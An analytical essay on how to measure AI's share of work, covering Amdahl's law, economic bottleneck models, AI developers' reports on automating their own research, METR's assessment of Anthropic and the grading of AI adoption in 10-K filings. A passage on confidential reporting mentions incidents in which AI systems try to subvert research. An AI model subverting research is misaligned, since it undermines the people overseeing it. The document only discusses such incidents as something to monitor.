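A hypothetical insurer settles each claim in ten steps. Eight are routine and take 3 minutes each, while two need judgement and take 18 minutes each. Labour costs $1 a minute, so the routine steps cost $24 and the other two cost $36, for a total of $60 per claim. If AI takes over the eight routine steps at 10 cents each, the total falls to $36.80.

| How to weight AI's share | AI's share |
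|---|---|
| By number of steps | 80% |
| By what the steps cost before AI | 40% |
| By what they cost afterwards | 2% |

The insurer now settles 63% more claims per dollar, which is a large gain but far less than "AI does 80% of the work" might suggest. If the price of AI falls by another 99%, the insurer saves 79 cents on a $36.80 claim, or about 2%. AI's share weighted by old costs shows how much the insurer could gain by adopting AI, while the share weighted by new costs shows how little it could gain from still cheaper AI in the same steps. A count of steps doesn't measure either gain. Anthropic gives a similar warning about its customers' work, noting that if a developer uses Claude for ten changes, nine may be small edits to documentation and one a critical repair.

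Jones and Tonetti find this pattern across the US economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). They estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The share of income going to the owners of machines and other capital rose only from 35% to 42%, and economic growth didn't surge. The task estimates rely on asking ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated, a method Jones and Tonetti call "heroic", so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Their evidence on computers is firmer. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of income has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%.

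Jones and Tonetti explain why a large AI share can mean a small gain in output using the idea of "weak links". Every task is essential, so the scarcest ones limit output however cheap the others become. They therefore assume a low elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.3. Software is about 2% of GDP, so making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by just 0.9%, or by 2% at an elasticity of 0.5. If AI did all the work behind a third of GDP with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by 18%.

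That last result depends heavily on its assumptions. At an elasticity of 0.75, GDP would more than triple. The calculation also holds everything else constant, so it leaves out what displaced workers would produce in other jobs. If all the resources freed by AI moved into the remaining work without loss, the gain would be 50% by Amdahl's formula.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives the economist Pascual Restrepo's formal definition of a bottleneck. A task is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of the task done or the value of one more unit of it. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may go on doing some tasks for decades, such as caring for a confused patient overnight or rewiring a renovated building. Such work would take up a growing share of all spending as other things became cheap.

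They also estimate that US total factor productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would have been 87% lower if machines had kept improving but had taken on no new tasks. AI's spread into work it doesn't yet do therefore matters more to a forecaster than further improvement at coding.

### Ways around the bottlenecks

AI researchers and executives generally expect much more than this. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously each camp takes bottlenecks. In Jones and Tonetti's main scenario, where AI continues the historical pattern, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would have been at a constant growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth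 of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because automation would come sooner than the economists assume.

Firms can get around a bottleneck by changing the work. Jones and Tonetti model a fixed list of tasks and treat inventions as new ways of doing them. Gustafson's scientists, however, used their faster machine for simulations that nobody had been able to run. An insurer might offer a simpler policy whose claims need no judgement, which would remove the two expensive steps without automating them. Firms that redesign their products this way can substitute cheap tasks for scarce ones more easily than historical estimates suggest.

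AI might also improve quality without lowering costs. If it judged difficult claims more accurately than the clerks at the same cost, the insurer would save nothing, but its customers would be better off. Calculations based on time and cost savings omit these gains.

Research is the most important exception because its gains can compound. Aghion and Bunel expect automating ordinary production to raise growth only until every firm has adopted AI, whereas automating the production of ideas could raise it permanently. They left this second effect out of their estimate because its size and timing are so uncertain. For example, AI can propose millions of new materials, but someone still has to test them.

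Jones and Tonetti include this feedback in their model, but weak links still slow it down. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues in which bottlenecks don't prevent runaway growth if automation spreads fast enough. The two papers disagree more about how long bottlenecks would last than about whether they exist.

### Where the share tells a forecaster most

Amdahl's formula also shows why the last few tasks matter so much:

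| Share of the job's original time that AI takes over (*a*) | Speed-up, AI 10 times faster | Speed-up, AI 100 times faster | Speed-up, AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

If AI works a hundred times faster than people, increasing its share of a job from 20% to 30% raises the overall speed-up by about 14%, from 1.25 times to 1.42 times. Increasing its share from 89% to 99% raises the speed-up sixfold, from 8.4 times to 50 times. This second increase is much smaller if AI is only ten times faster, because AI's own speed then becomes the limit. Anthropic uses similar reasoning when it argues that research could accelerate greatly even if people kept choosing its direction. The maximum speed-up is 11 times if choosing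 the direction takes 9% of the original work, and 100 times if it takes 1%.

The economy has a similar threshold. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth explodes only when AI takes over the last weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that the large gains are delayed because the vast majority of weak links must be automated first. In the main scenario, growth looks the same for the next 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3% of them forever, so past growth rates would be almost no help in predicting which will happen.

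AI's share is therefore most informative above about 90% of the time that a whole job used to take. Below 50%, even infinitely fast AI can't double output for the same mix of work. But small errors also matter most at high shares. If a company reports 95% and the true share is anywhere from 92% to 98%, the ceiling on output is between 12.5 and 50 times its earlier level. A forecaster would learn more from the hours people still put into each finished piece of work, because halving those hours doubles the ceiling.

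Companies don't reach this range even when AI writes nearly all their code. For the engineer who spends 35% of the week coding, raising AI's share of coding from 80% to 100% lifts the speed-up only from 1.34 to 1.46, if AI is ten times faster. The speed-up rises steeply only if AI also takes over design, review and coordination. Even then, software engineering is just one part of the economy, and automating it completely might add little to GDP. Automating AI research could matter sooner, because faster research could produce AI that removes bottlenecks elsewhere. At an AI developer, the most useful figure would be the human time spent on each completed research project, including choosing the project and checking the result.

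## What AI developers report about automating their own research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish staff polls, success rates, running times and test scores, each of which gives a partial view of how much research AI has taken over. No AI developer publishes how much time people spend on each research project it completes.

These three companies may matter more to a forecast of transformative AI than thousands of banks and retailers. A bank that automates its mortgage paperwork mostly benefits itself and its customers, but a developer that automates its research may produce a better model, which the bank, its competitors and the developer's own researchers can all use. Developers also get their strongest models first. Anthropic's staff worked with the model Claude Mythos Preview before its release, so any effect on research could have appeared first in Anthropic's figures.

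Because this evidence comes from only three developers, one company's unusual counting rule could account for the whole trend, whereas in a survey of thousands of firms it would hardly affect the average.

### Anthropic's staff poll

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI model. The question covered only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, which excludes the exploratory tools and long-deferred clean-up work that make Anthropic's code volume hard to interpret.

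The poll therefore asked about uplift, but staff could only guess what they would have produced without AI. Anthropic expects the true uplift was somewhat lower than 4, partly because trials have shown that developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had already criticised an earlier staff survey that Anthropic cited in its February 2026 Risk Report. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, its framing and the level of detail in its questions.

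The volume of code is a rough check on the poll. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output, though others at METR disagree. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and uses standard economic models of how coding combines with other work.

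A common model of this kind, the Cobb-Douglas function, raises each input to a power that reflects its importance and multiplies the results. If the power for coding is 0.35 and nothing else changes, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^0.35, or 2.07. If the power is 0.11, the share of the week that Microsoft's developers spent coding, output is multiplied by only 1.26. A doubling is therefore plausible if coding is a large part of AI research, but the extra code is probably worth less per line than the old code.

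### Tests that Claude grades

Anthropic also measures how often Claude succeeds at the work its staff give it. A separate copy of Claude reads records of coding sessions and counts a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session could count as successful despite an error if the user didn't notice it. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can move the rate in the short term.

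A second test, of models' judgement, used 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. Anthropic showed various models only the work up to that point and asked each what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's actual step. It chose the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model in November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

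Those moments favoured the models because the researcher had made a mistake in each one. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20% of the time. If one decision in ten were a wrong turn and the rest were strong, a model with these two success rates would beat the researcher about 24% of the time. It could be useful as a second opinion, but replacing the researcher with it would make most decisions worse.

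Claude does much better when someone else sets the goal. In one standard test, Anthropic gives a model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic cautions that the 52-times figure depends on how inefficient the starting code is and isn't a speed-up of real training.

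In another project, agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

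Anthropic reports that faster work has made human code review a new bottleneck, consistent with Amdahl's law, and that staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. A Claude reviewer checks every proposed change before it merges. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. It would have missed the rest, which suggests that the company still needed people to review important code.

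### Has Anthropic's progress doubled?

Even if researchers really do four times as much, AI won't improve four times as fast, because progress doesn't depend only on their work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, attributes progress to more computing power for training and better algorithms. If each normally contributes half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If algorithms normally contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

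Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and AI speeds up only the researchers' work, that work must speed up by the square of the improvement in algorithms, or between 4 and 9 times. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift the company had observed, and finds that estimate much too high.

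| Whose estimate | Staff speed-up needed to double AI progress |
|---|---|
| Redwood Research | About 5 times |
| AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, according to Redwood Research | About 8 times |
| Cotra | About 10 times |
| Anthropic, according to Redwood Research | About 40 times |

On all four estimates, the March median of 4 was too low to double progress. By November, according to Cotra, Anthropic staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12 from internal models, which would be enough on three of the four. The estimates differ so much that even a perfect staff survey would leave the pace of AI progress very uncertain.

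A doubling matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra's summary of the policy, Anthropic crosses the threshold when AI capabilities improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

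The private version of the report was much less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A forecaster with only the public wording couldn't have distinguished 1.97 from 1.3.

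In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

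The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Their main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

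That interval understates the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. The all-developer figure may be lower because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the company's later growth. The tests also consist mainly of well-specified tasks, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

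METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the increase in pace from 1 to 1.9 times the old rate, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can examine the test scores but have to take the explanation for them largely on trust.

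Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold and that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. There is fairly good evidence that progress has sped up, but much weaker evidence that it will keep speeding up, because one year of data is too short to show compounding.

### The work that Claude led

In September 2026, Anthropic published a more direct estimate of AI research automation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes three measures: how much AI research and development AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates computing power. By the first measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

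People still supervised the 26% of work that Claude "led". Anthropic's own models rated how much of the work Claude had led, so the result depends on what the rater counts as leading. Suppose a researcher asks whether a new training method works. Claude chooses the experiments, runs them and writes up the results, and the researcher then rejects one of its conclusions. One rater might classify the project as led by Claude, which made most of the decisions, while another might classify it as led by the researcher, who chose the question and had the final word. The rise since February is informative only if the rater and its instructions stayed the same.

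Claude's share also depends on how the work is weighted. If Claude led many small investigations and people led the few large ones, Claude's share would be much higher by number of projects than by the time a person would have needed. If the 26% does refer to the time the work would once have taken, removing all of that time would make researchers only 1.35 times as fast, far below even Redwood Research's requirement for doubling progress. In that case, if AI has doubled Anthropic's progress, most of the gain must have come from work that people still led with Claude's help.

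### How much OpenAI's agents run, and how often they succeed

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives more detail about its methods than most developer reports. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

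In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so agents ran for about 25 hours for each day a person worked. Before June, agents' total running time was lower than total human working time.

Running time measures input rather than output. If three agents spend eight hours on the same bug and only one fixes it, the company records three agent-workdays for one repair. An agent that watches a training run overnight adds hours even if nothing goes wrong. A faster model could do the same work in half the time, which would lower the figure even though AI had become more useful.

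Spending on agents has the same weakness. In mid-August the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. By October the median was $2,400. Spending may have risen because researchers find agents useful or because managers encourage their use, but it could also have risen because researchers switched to a more expensive model or used agents wastefully. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

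Researchers at OpenAI posted fewer requests in one of the company's main internal channels for technical help, and OpenAI found no sign that they had moved to another channel run by people. One team stopped holding its help sessions. This evidence is harder to dismiss, since nobody had a reason to inflate the figures, and it shows AI replacing a specific kind of human work. Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown significantly as well.

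OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up, reports how often agents succeeded when working unaided. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

With a spread this wide, the average success rate can rise even if the agents don't improve. Suppose researchers delegate only these two kinds of task, and agents keep succeeding at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of the others. If monitoring grows from a quarter of the tasks to three quarters, the overall success rate rises from 38.5% to 65.5%.

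OpenAI's September data suggest a shift towards tasks that suit agents, which may explain part of the rise from 23% to 46%. Between January and August, the use of agents increased in every category of research, with notable growth in monitoring and technical help. The rise could also understate how much agents improved, because researchers who trust agents more may give them harder tasks of the same length. Repeating a fixed set of tasks with each new model would distinguish improvements in agents from changes in how researchers delegate.

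The grading adds further uncertainty. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded, and it excluded tasks with unclear outcomes. If agents succeed at 40 of 100 tasks, fail at 30, and the other 30 have unclear outcomes, this method gives a success rate of 57%, although only 40% clearly succeeded. Tasks could also count as successes when people had helped. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

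OpenAI sorted its agents' work using Epoch AI's task list for AI research, which divides the process into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. That may be partly because the work was measured by the amount of text, and deciding which project to pursue takes far fewer words than writing the code for it. But OpenAI also says people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

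### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind also used an index of test scores but reached a different conclusion from Anthropic. In its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, it found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

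A few weeks later, by contrast, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains. He said this in an interview published on 29 November and relayed in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both accounts could be true. AI might help the company release models sooner without increasing each year's gain in ability, or its contribution might have grown after the period that the October report covered. It might also have offset a slowdown as ideas became harder to find, so that the index stayed steady despite a real contribution from AI. But the October finding deserves more weight, because it compares scores over time, while the interview included no measurement of AI's contribution.

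The Google DeepMind and Anthropic results do not clearly conflict either. Anthropic may have automated more of its research, or the difference may come from the choice of tests and baseline period. METR's lowest estimate for Anthropic was 1.1, which would be hard to distinguish from Google DeepMind's steady trend.

### Measures that are hard to inflate

In March 2026, before most of these reports appeared, Chan and colleagues assessed how easily companies could collect each of their 14 proposed measures, how sensitive the information would be, and what might distort it. Four of the measures concern money, people and computing power:

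| Measure | What would suggest automation | What else could change it | How sensitive it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing's share of research spending | A rise | Larger training runs, chip prices, waste | Moderate |
| Researchers' use of time | A shift from doing research to directing and checking AI | New company priorities | Low to moderate |
| Number of AI researchers | A fall | Funding, the job market, changes of strategy | Moderate to high |
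| Allocation of computing power | A shift towards running AI for internal work | More efficient models, customer demand | High |

Computing's share of research spending is among the hardest measures to inflate, because companies already track research costs for budgets and taxes. A developer could exaggerate it only by reclassifying costs or misstating its accounts. The number of researchers is also hard to misstate, because personnel departments keep records and outsiders can check a company's claims against profiles on sites like LinkedIn. But a company can raise its AI agents' total running time within a day by starting more agents.

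Computing's share of spending is hard to inflate, but it can rise for reasons other than automation. Suppose a developer spends $8 billion a year on computing power for research and $2 billion on everything else, a computing share of 80%. If it doubles its computing budget to train a larger model, the share rises to 89% without AI taking over any work. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest reading this measure alongside the allocation of computing power, which would show whether the extra money went to training or to running agents.

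Headcount, by contrast, can understate automation. Until AI can do all of the research, each person may become more valuable by directing many agents, so a company may hire more people as automation advances. A fall in headcount at a company that was otherwise still growing would be strong evidence of automation, but it could come very late.

How researchers spend their time is the closest measure of the human hours that limit research speed. Chan and colleagues propose software that records which activities appear on a researcher's screen, such as writing code, planning experiments or reviewing an agent's work. These records would be more reliable than researchers' recollections and harder to exaggerate than answers to a poll about productivity. The software would miss thinking done away from the screen, and staff might object to the surveillance. OpenAI's November report covers both how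 researchers spend their time and agent use relative to labour costs, so developers can collect at least some of this information.

Companies track computing power closely because it is expensive, but someone still has to sort each job into a category. The allocation can also change for reasons unrelated to automation. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and within a week the computing power used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Other models received about 85% of the computing power that Astra-class models lost. A forecaster who saw only the fall might have wrongly concluded that research was slowing.

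Chan and colleagues warn that many of their measures are lagging indicators of automation, because they record changes that have already happened in the company. The measures could still be leading indicators for the wider economy if faster research took time to reach other firms. Tests of AI's ability to do research might provide earlier warning, but they are weaker evidence of whether anyone uses that ability at work.

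### Who should receive the figures

OpenAI argues that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and it plans to keep reporting even without such a rule. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules on the same weekend as its September report (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). A legal duty would stop companies from publishing only when the figures suited them. It would also need to set common definitions, because Anthropic's 26% of work led by Claude and OpenAI's 46% of tasks completed unaided measure different things.

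Public reporting is limited because a company that fears helping its rivals will resist publishing the details that explain why its research has sped up. METR encountered this at Anthropic, which said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments build confidential reporting systems for the most sensitive measures. They suggest starting with the allocation of computing power, the share of research spending that goes to computing, AI's role in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI systems try to subvert research. Companies would still collect most of the data themselves and might understate automation if they feared government intervention, so outside organisations would need to check the data. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable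 to its internal risk teams' access, and to have them monitor its key measures.

Governments could publish industry-wide figures to protect each company's secrets, but these would obscure an acceleration at a single developer, the event that matters most to a forecaster. If one of five equally large developers doubled its pace of research while the others kept the same pace, the industry average would rise by only a fifth.

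## What annual reports and prospectuses say about AI use

AI developers choose what to publish about their own research and when. Listed companies must file reports with the SEC, and false statements in those reports can lead to expensive lawsuits. However, no US rule requires a company to disclose AI's share of its output, even if AI does most of its work.

### What the law requires

A fact is legally material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important, a test the US Supreme Court set in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). SEC rules list the subjects that a 10-K must cover, including the company's business, its main risks and known trends likely to affect its results, but AI is not a separate item on the list. *Determinants and Information Content of Voluntary Artificial Intelligence Disclosure*, by Cao, Liu and colleagues, points out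 that there is no explicit standard for reporting on AI, so companies largely decide for themselves what to disclose.

If AI's share of new code at a software company rose from 20% to 80% and engineering costs fell by a third, the company would probably have to discuss the fall in costs, because investors would care about it. It could do so without mentioning AI's share of new code.

A company usually takes no legal risk by leaving AI out of its annual report, so a 10-K that doesn't mention AI is weak evidence that the company doesn't use it. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue over pure silence under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, although they can sue over half-truths. A company would take a legal risk, for example, if it advertised its savings from AI but hid the failure of the project behind them.

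The legal consequences of a false claim depend on where the company makes it:

| | S-1 | 10-K | Blog post by a listed company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must investors prove intent or recklessness? | No, when suing the company | Usually | Usually |
| Who vouches for the content? | Top executives and most directors sign it | Top executives certify it; most directors sign it | Nobody has to |
| Does the law protect honest forecasts that turn out wrong? | Not in a company's first public share sale | Yes, under certain conditions | Yes, under certain conditions |

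Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, claims that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions. LeMagIT put the claim in a headline the next day, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). Anthropic had published its earlier figure of over 80% in June, when it had no public shareholders.

Liability for an S-1 depends on what it contains when it takes effect, and Anthropic was still amending its S-1 on 17 November. The SEC declared it effective the next day, and Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). If the final version contained a materially false statement, investors who lost money because of it could sue without proving that Anthropic meant to deceive them.

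This threat makes companies less likely to invent a figure, but an honest figure can still be imprecise. Because Anthropic didn't define a "contribution", an investor would struggle to prove that "over 90%" was false. It would be even harder to show that the shares would have sold for less if the company had reported 85%.

Liability also encourages companies to include warnings, because investors have a weaker case if the company disclosed the risk. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing as a business plan centered on recursive self-improvement, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The plan is good evidence of what Anthropic is trying to do, but the warning is weaker evidence of how likely its managers think failure is, since a careful lawyer would include it even if the chance were small.

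### How researchers grade a 10-K

A 10-K can run to hundreds of pages and mention AI in only a few paragraphs. Researchers therefore search for AI-related words and have a language model classify the passages that contain them. They check some of the classifications by hand, then combine all the results by company and year.

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used this method on the 10-Ks of 510 companies from the S&P 500, an index of large US listed companies, for the years 2016 to 2025. Its list of about fifty search terms includes "transformer", which can mean a kind of neural network or a piece of electrical equipment. A search of a power company's 10-K would therefore return many irrelevant paragraphs, which the language model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, has to filter out. The model graded each company from 1 to 5 for each year.

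| Grade | What the company describes | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No current use; at most, AI as a risk, a future need or something competitors do | 68.5% | 65.0% | 50.1% | 31.3% | 18.1% |
| 2 | Exploring AI or preparing to use it | 4.9% | 8.2% | 13.5% | 15.8% | 15.3% |
| 3 | AI in specific products or processes, with no emphasis on financial effects | 22.1% | 21.9% | 26.2% | 37.5% | 45.2% |
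| 4 | AI in full use, with explicit expectations of savings or revenue | 0.8% | 1.8% | 4.8% | 6.4% | 10.0% |
| 5 | AI at the core of strategy and financial performance, across the business | 3.7% | 3.1% | 5.4% | 9.0% | 11.4% |

An invented passage from an insurer's 10-K shows how the scale works: "We use machine learning to settle 70% of motor claims and expect this to reduce our expenses by $40 million next year. Competitors may adopt AI faster than we do." The second sentence alone would earn a 1, because it only describes a risk. Using machine learning to settle claims raises the grade to 3, and the expected saving raises it to 4. The passage falls short of a 5 because the insurer describes using AI in only one part of its business.

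The insurer's 70% is a proper AI share, but the grade would still be 4 if the insurer had written 7%. The scale measures how widely and seriously a company says it uses AI, which is closer to adoption than to AI share.

### One fifth or two thirds

Yu and colleagues focus on companies graded 4 or 5, whose share rose from 5% in 2022 to 21% in 2025. With grade 3 included, the share rose from 27% to 67%. They label grade 3 the "pilot" phase, but its definition describes AI already part of a product or process. The payments company Fiserv, for example, received a 3 for stating that it currently uses AI in customer service, analytics and fraud prevention. It would be as accurate to report that two thirds of these companies described using AI in 2025 as to report that one fifth did.

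Half of the technology companies received a 5 in 2025, and two thirds of all companies with that grade were technology companies. Yu and colleagues also say that technology companies made up two thirds of those graded 4 or 5, but their sector percentages imply about 44%. Adoption outside technology was therefore broader than the two-thirds figure suggests.

Some companies probably score highly because they supply the AI industry, whether or not AI does much of their own work. The chipmaker Nvidia has scored 5 every year since 2016, and Amphenol, which makes connectors used in data centres, rose from 1 in 2023 to 5 in 2025. The scale doesn't separate such suppliers from companies that use AI themselves, so a forecaster who wants to know how much work AI has taken over would need to do so.

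A company with a 5, the top grade, also can't rise any further. Alphabet has had a 5 since 2016, so its grade didn't change when AI's share of Google's new code doubled between October 2024 and the autumn of 2025.

Low grades can be misleading too. Apple and Netflix received a 1 in all ten years. Yu and colleagues consider Apple's grade plausible because many observers think the company lags behind its peers in AI. But Netflix has long used machine learning to recommend programmes, so its grade suggests that some companies write little about AI in their 10-Ks. Tyson Foods fell from 4 in 2023 to 1 in 2024. It may have abandoned a project, but such a large drop in one year seems more likely to be the result of a rewritten paragraph in its 10-K.

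Yu and colleagues checked grades by hand and found them largely in line with common expectations, but they don't report how often a human reader and the model agreed. At least one grade is inconsistent. The retailer Best Buy has a 2 for 2024 in their table of examples but a 1 in their full list of companies.

They also compared average grades by industry with two outside sources. The correlation was 0.76 with the Census Bureau's business survey and 0.87 with 2025 payment data from Ramp, a corporate card provider. This is good evidence that the grades put industries in roughly the right order, with software companies well ahead of utilities. It doesn't show that any one company's grade is right, or that a year-to-year rise reflects more use of AI rather than more writing about it.

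### Profit, staff and market value

Yu and colleagues tested whether adoption goes with better results by comparing each company with itself in other years, allowing for changes that affected all companies in the same year. Outside technology, companies' net profit margins were 2.7 percentage points lower at grade 3 than at grade 1, but 12.6 points higher at grade 5. Technology companies' margins were about 5 points higher at grade 5 than at grade 1.

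Yu and colleagues describe the pattern outside technology as a J-curve, in which companies pay for new systems and reorganisation first and benefit later. The upper end of that curve depends on only 19 companies. The dip at grade 3 is no longer statistically significant after allowing for changes in each sector each year, so the evidence for an early dip is weak.

The scale itself may also create part of the link with profit. A company gets a 4 for writing about the savings or revenue it expects from AI, and a 5 for presenting AI as central to its financial performance. Suppose two retailers install the same AI system, but only one makes money from it. That retailer has more to tell its investors, so it will probably get the higher grade. Higher grades would then go with higher profits even if both companies use AI equally. Yu and colleagues describe their results as correlations, not as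 effects of AI.

Staffing results show no sign of large-scale job cuts up to 2025. Companies at grade 5 had more employees than those at grade 1, by about 36% in technology and about 20% in other sectors. Yu and colleagues think this is mainly because larger companies can adopt AI more easily. Revenue per employee was no higher at grade 5 than at grade 1, so reported adoption rose without a measurable gain in productivity.

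Investors seem to value AI across the technology sector more than they reward individual adopters. Yu and colleagues measured company valuations with a version of Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets. Among technology companies, q was 13% to 15% higher at grades 2 to 5 than at grade 1, but most of that difference disappeared after allowing for sector-wide changes each year. Outside technology, q was 23% lower at grade 5. Much of that gap came from two companies, Align Technology and Paycom, whose market values had fallen for other reasons.

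### When one word makes a company an adopter

Counting keywords is simpler than grading passages but much easier to get wrong. *The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) searched the filings of US bank holding companies for terms such as "ChatGPT", "Claude", "AI-powered" and "digital transformation", and counted a bank as an adopter if there was a single match in any quarter. Of the 126 banks with complete data, 41 counted as adopters.

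Under this rule, a bank could count as an adopter if it described a new mobile app as part of its digital transformation. A bank with a director called Claude might also count, unless someone removed such matches. A bank with no AI might count if it warned investors about criminals using generative AI to impersonate its customers.

Kikuchi estimates that adoption reduced banks' return on equity (profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital) by 4.28 percentage points, and attributes this to the cost of introducing AI. The average return in the data was 10.8%, so AI would have had to reduce a typical bank's profit by about two fifths. An effect that large is hard to believe, because the banks counted as adopters are only known to have used one of these terms in a filing.

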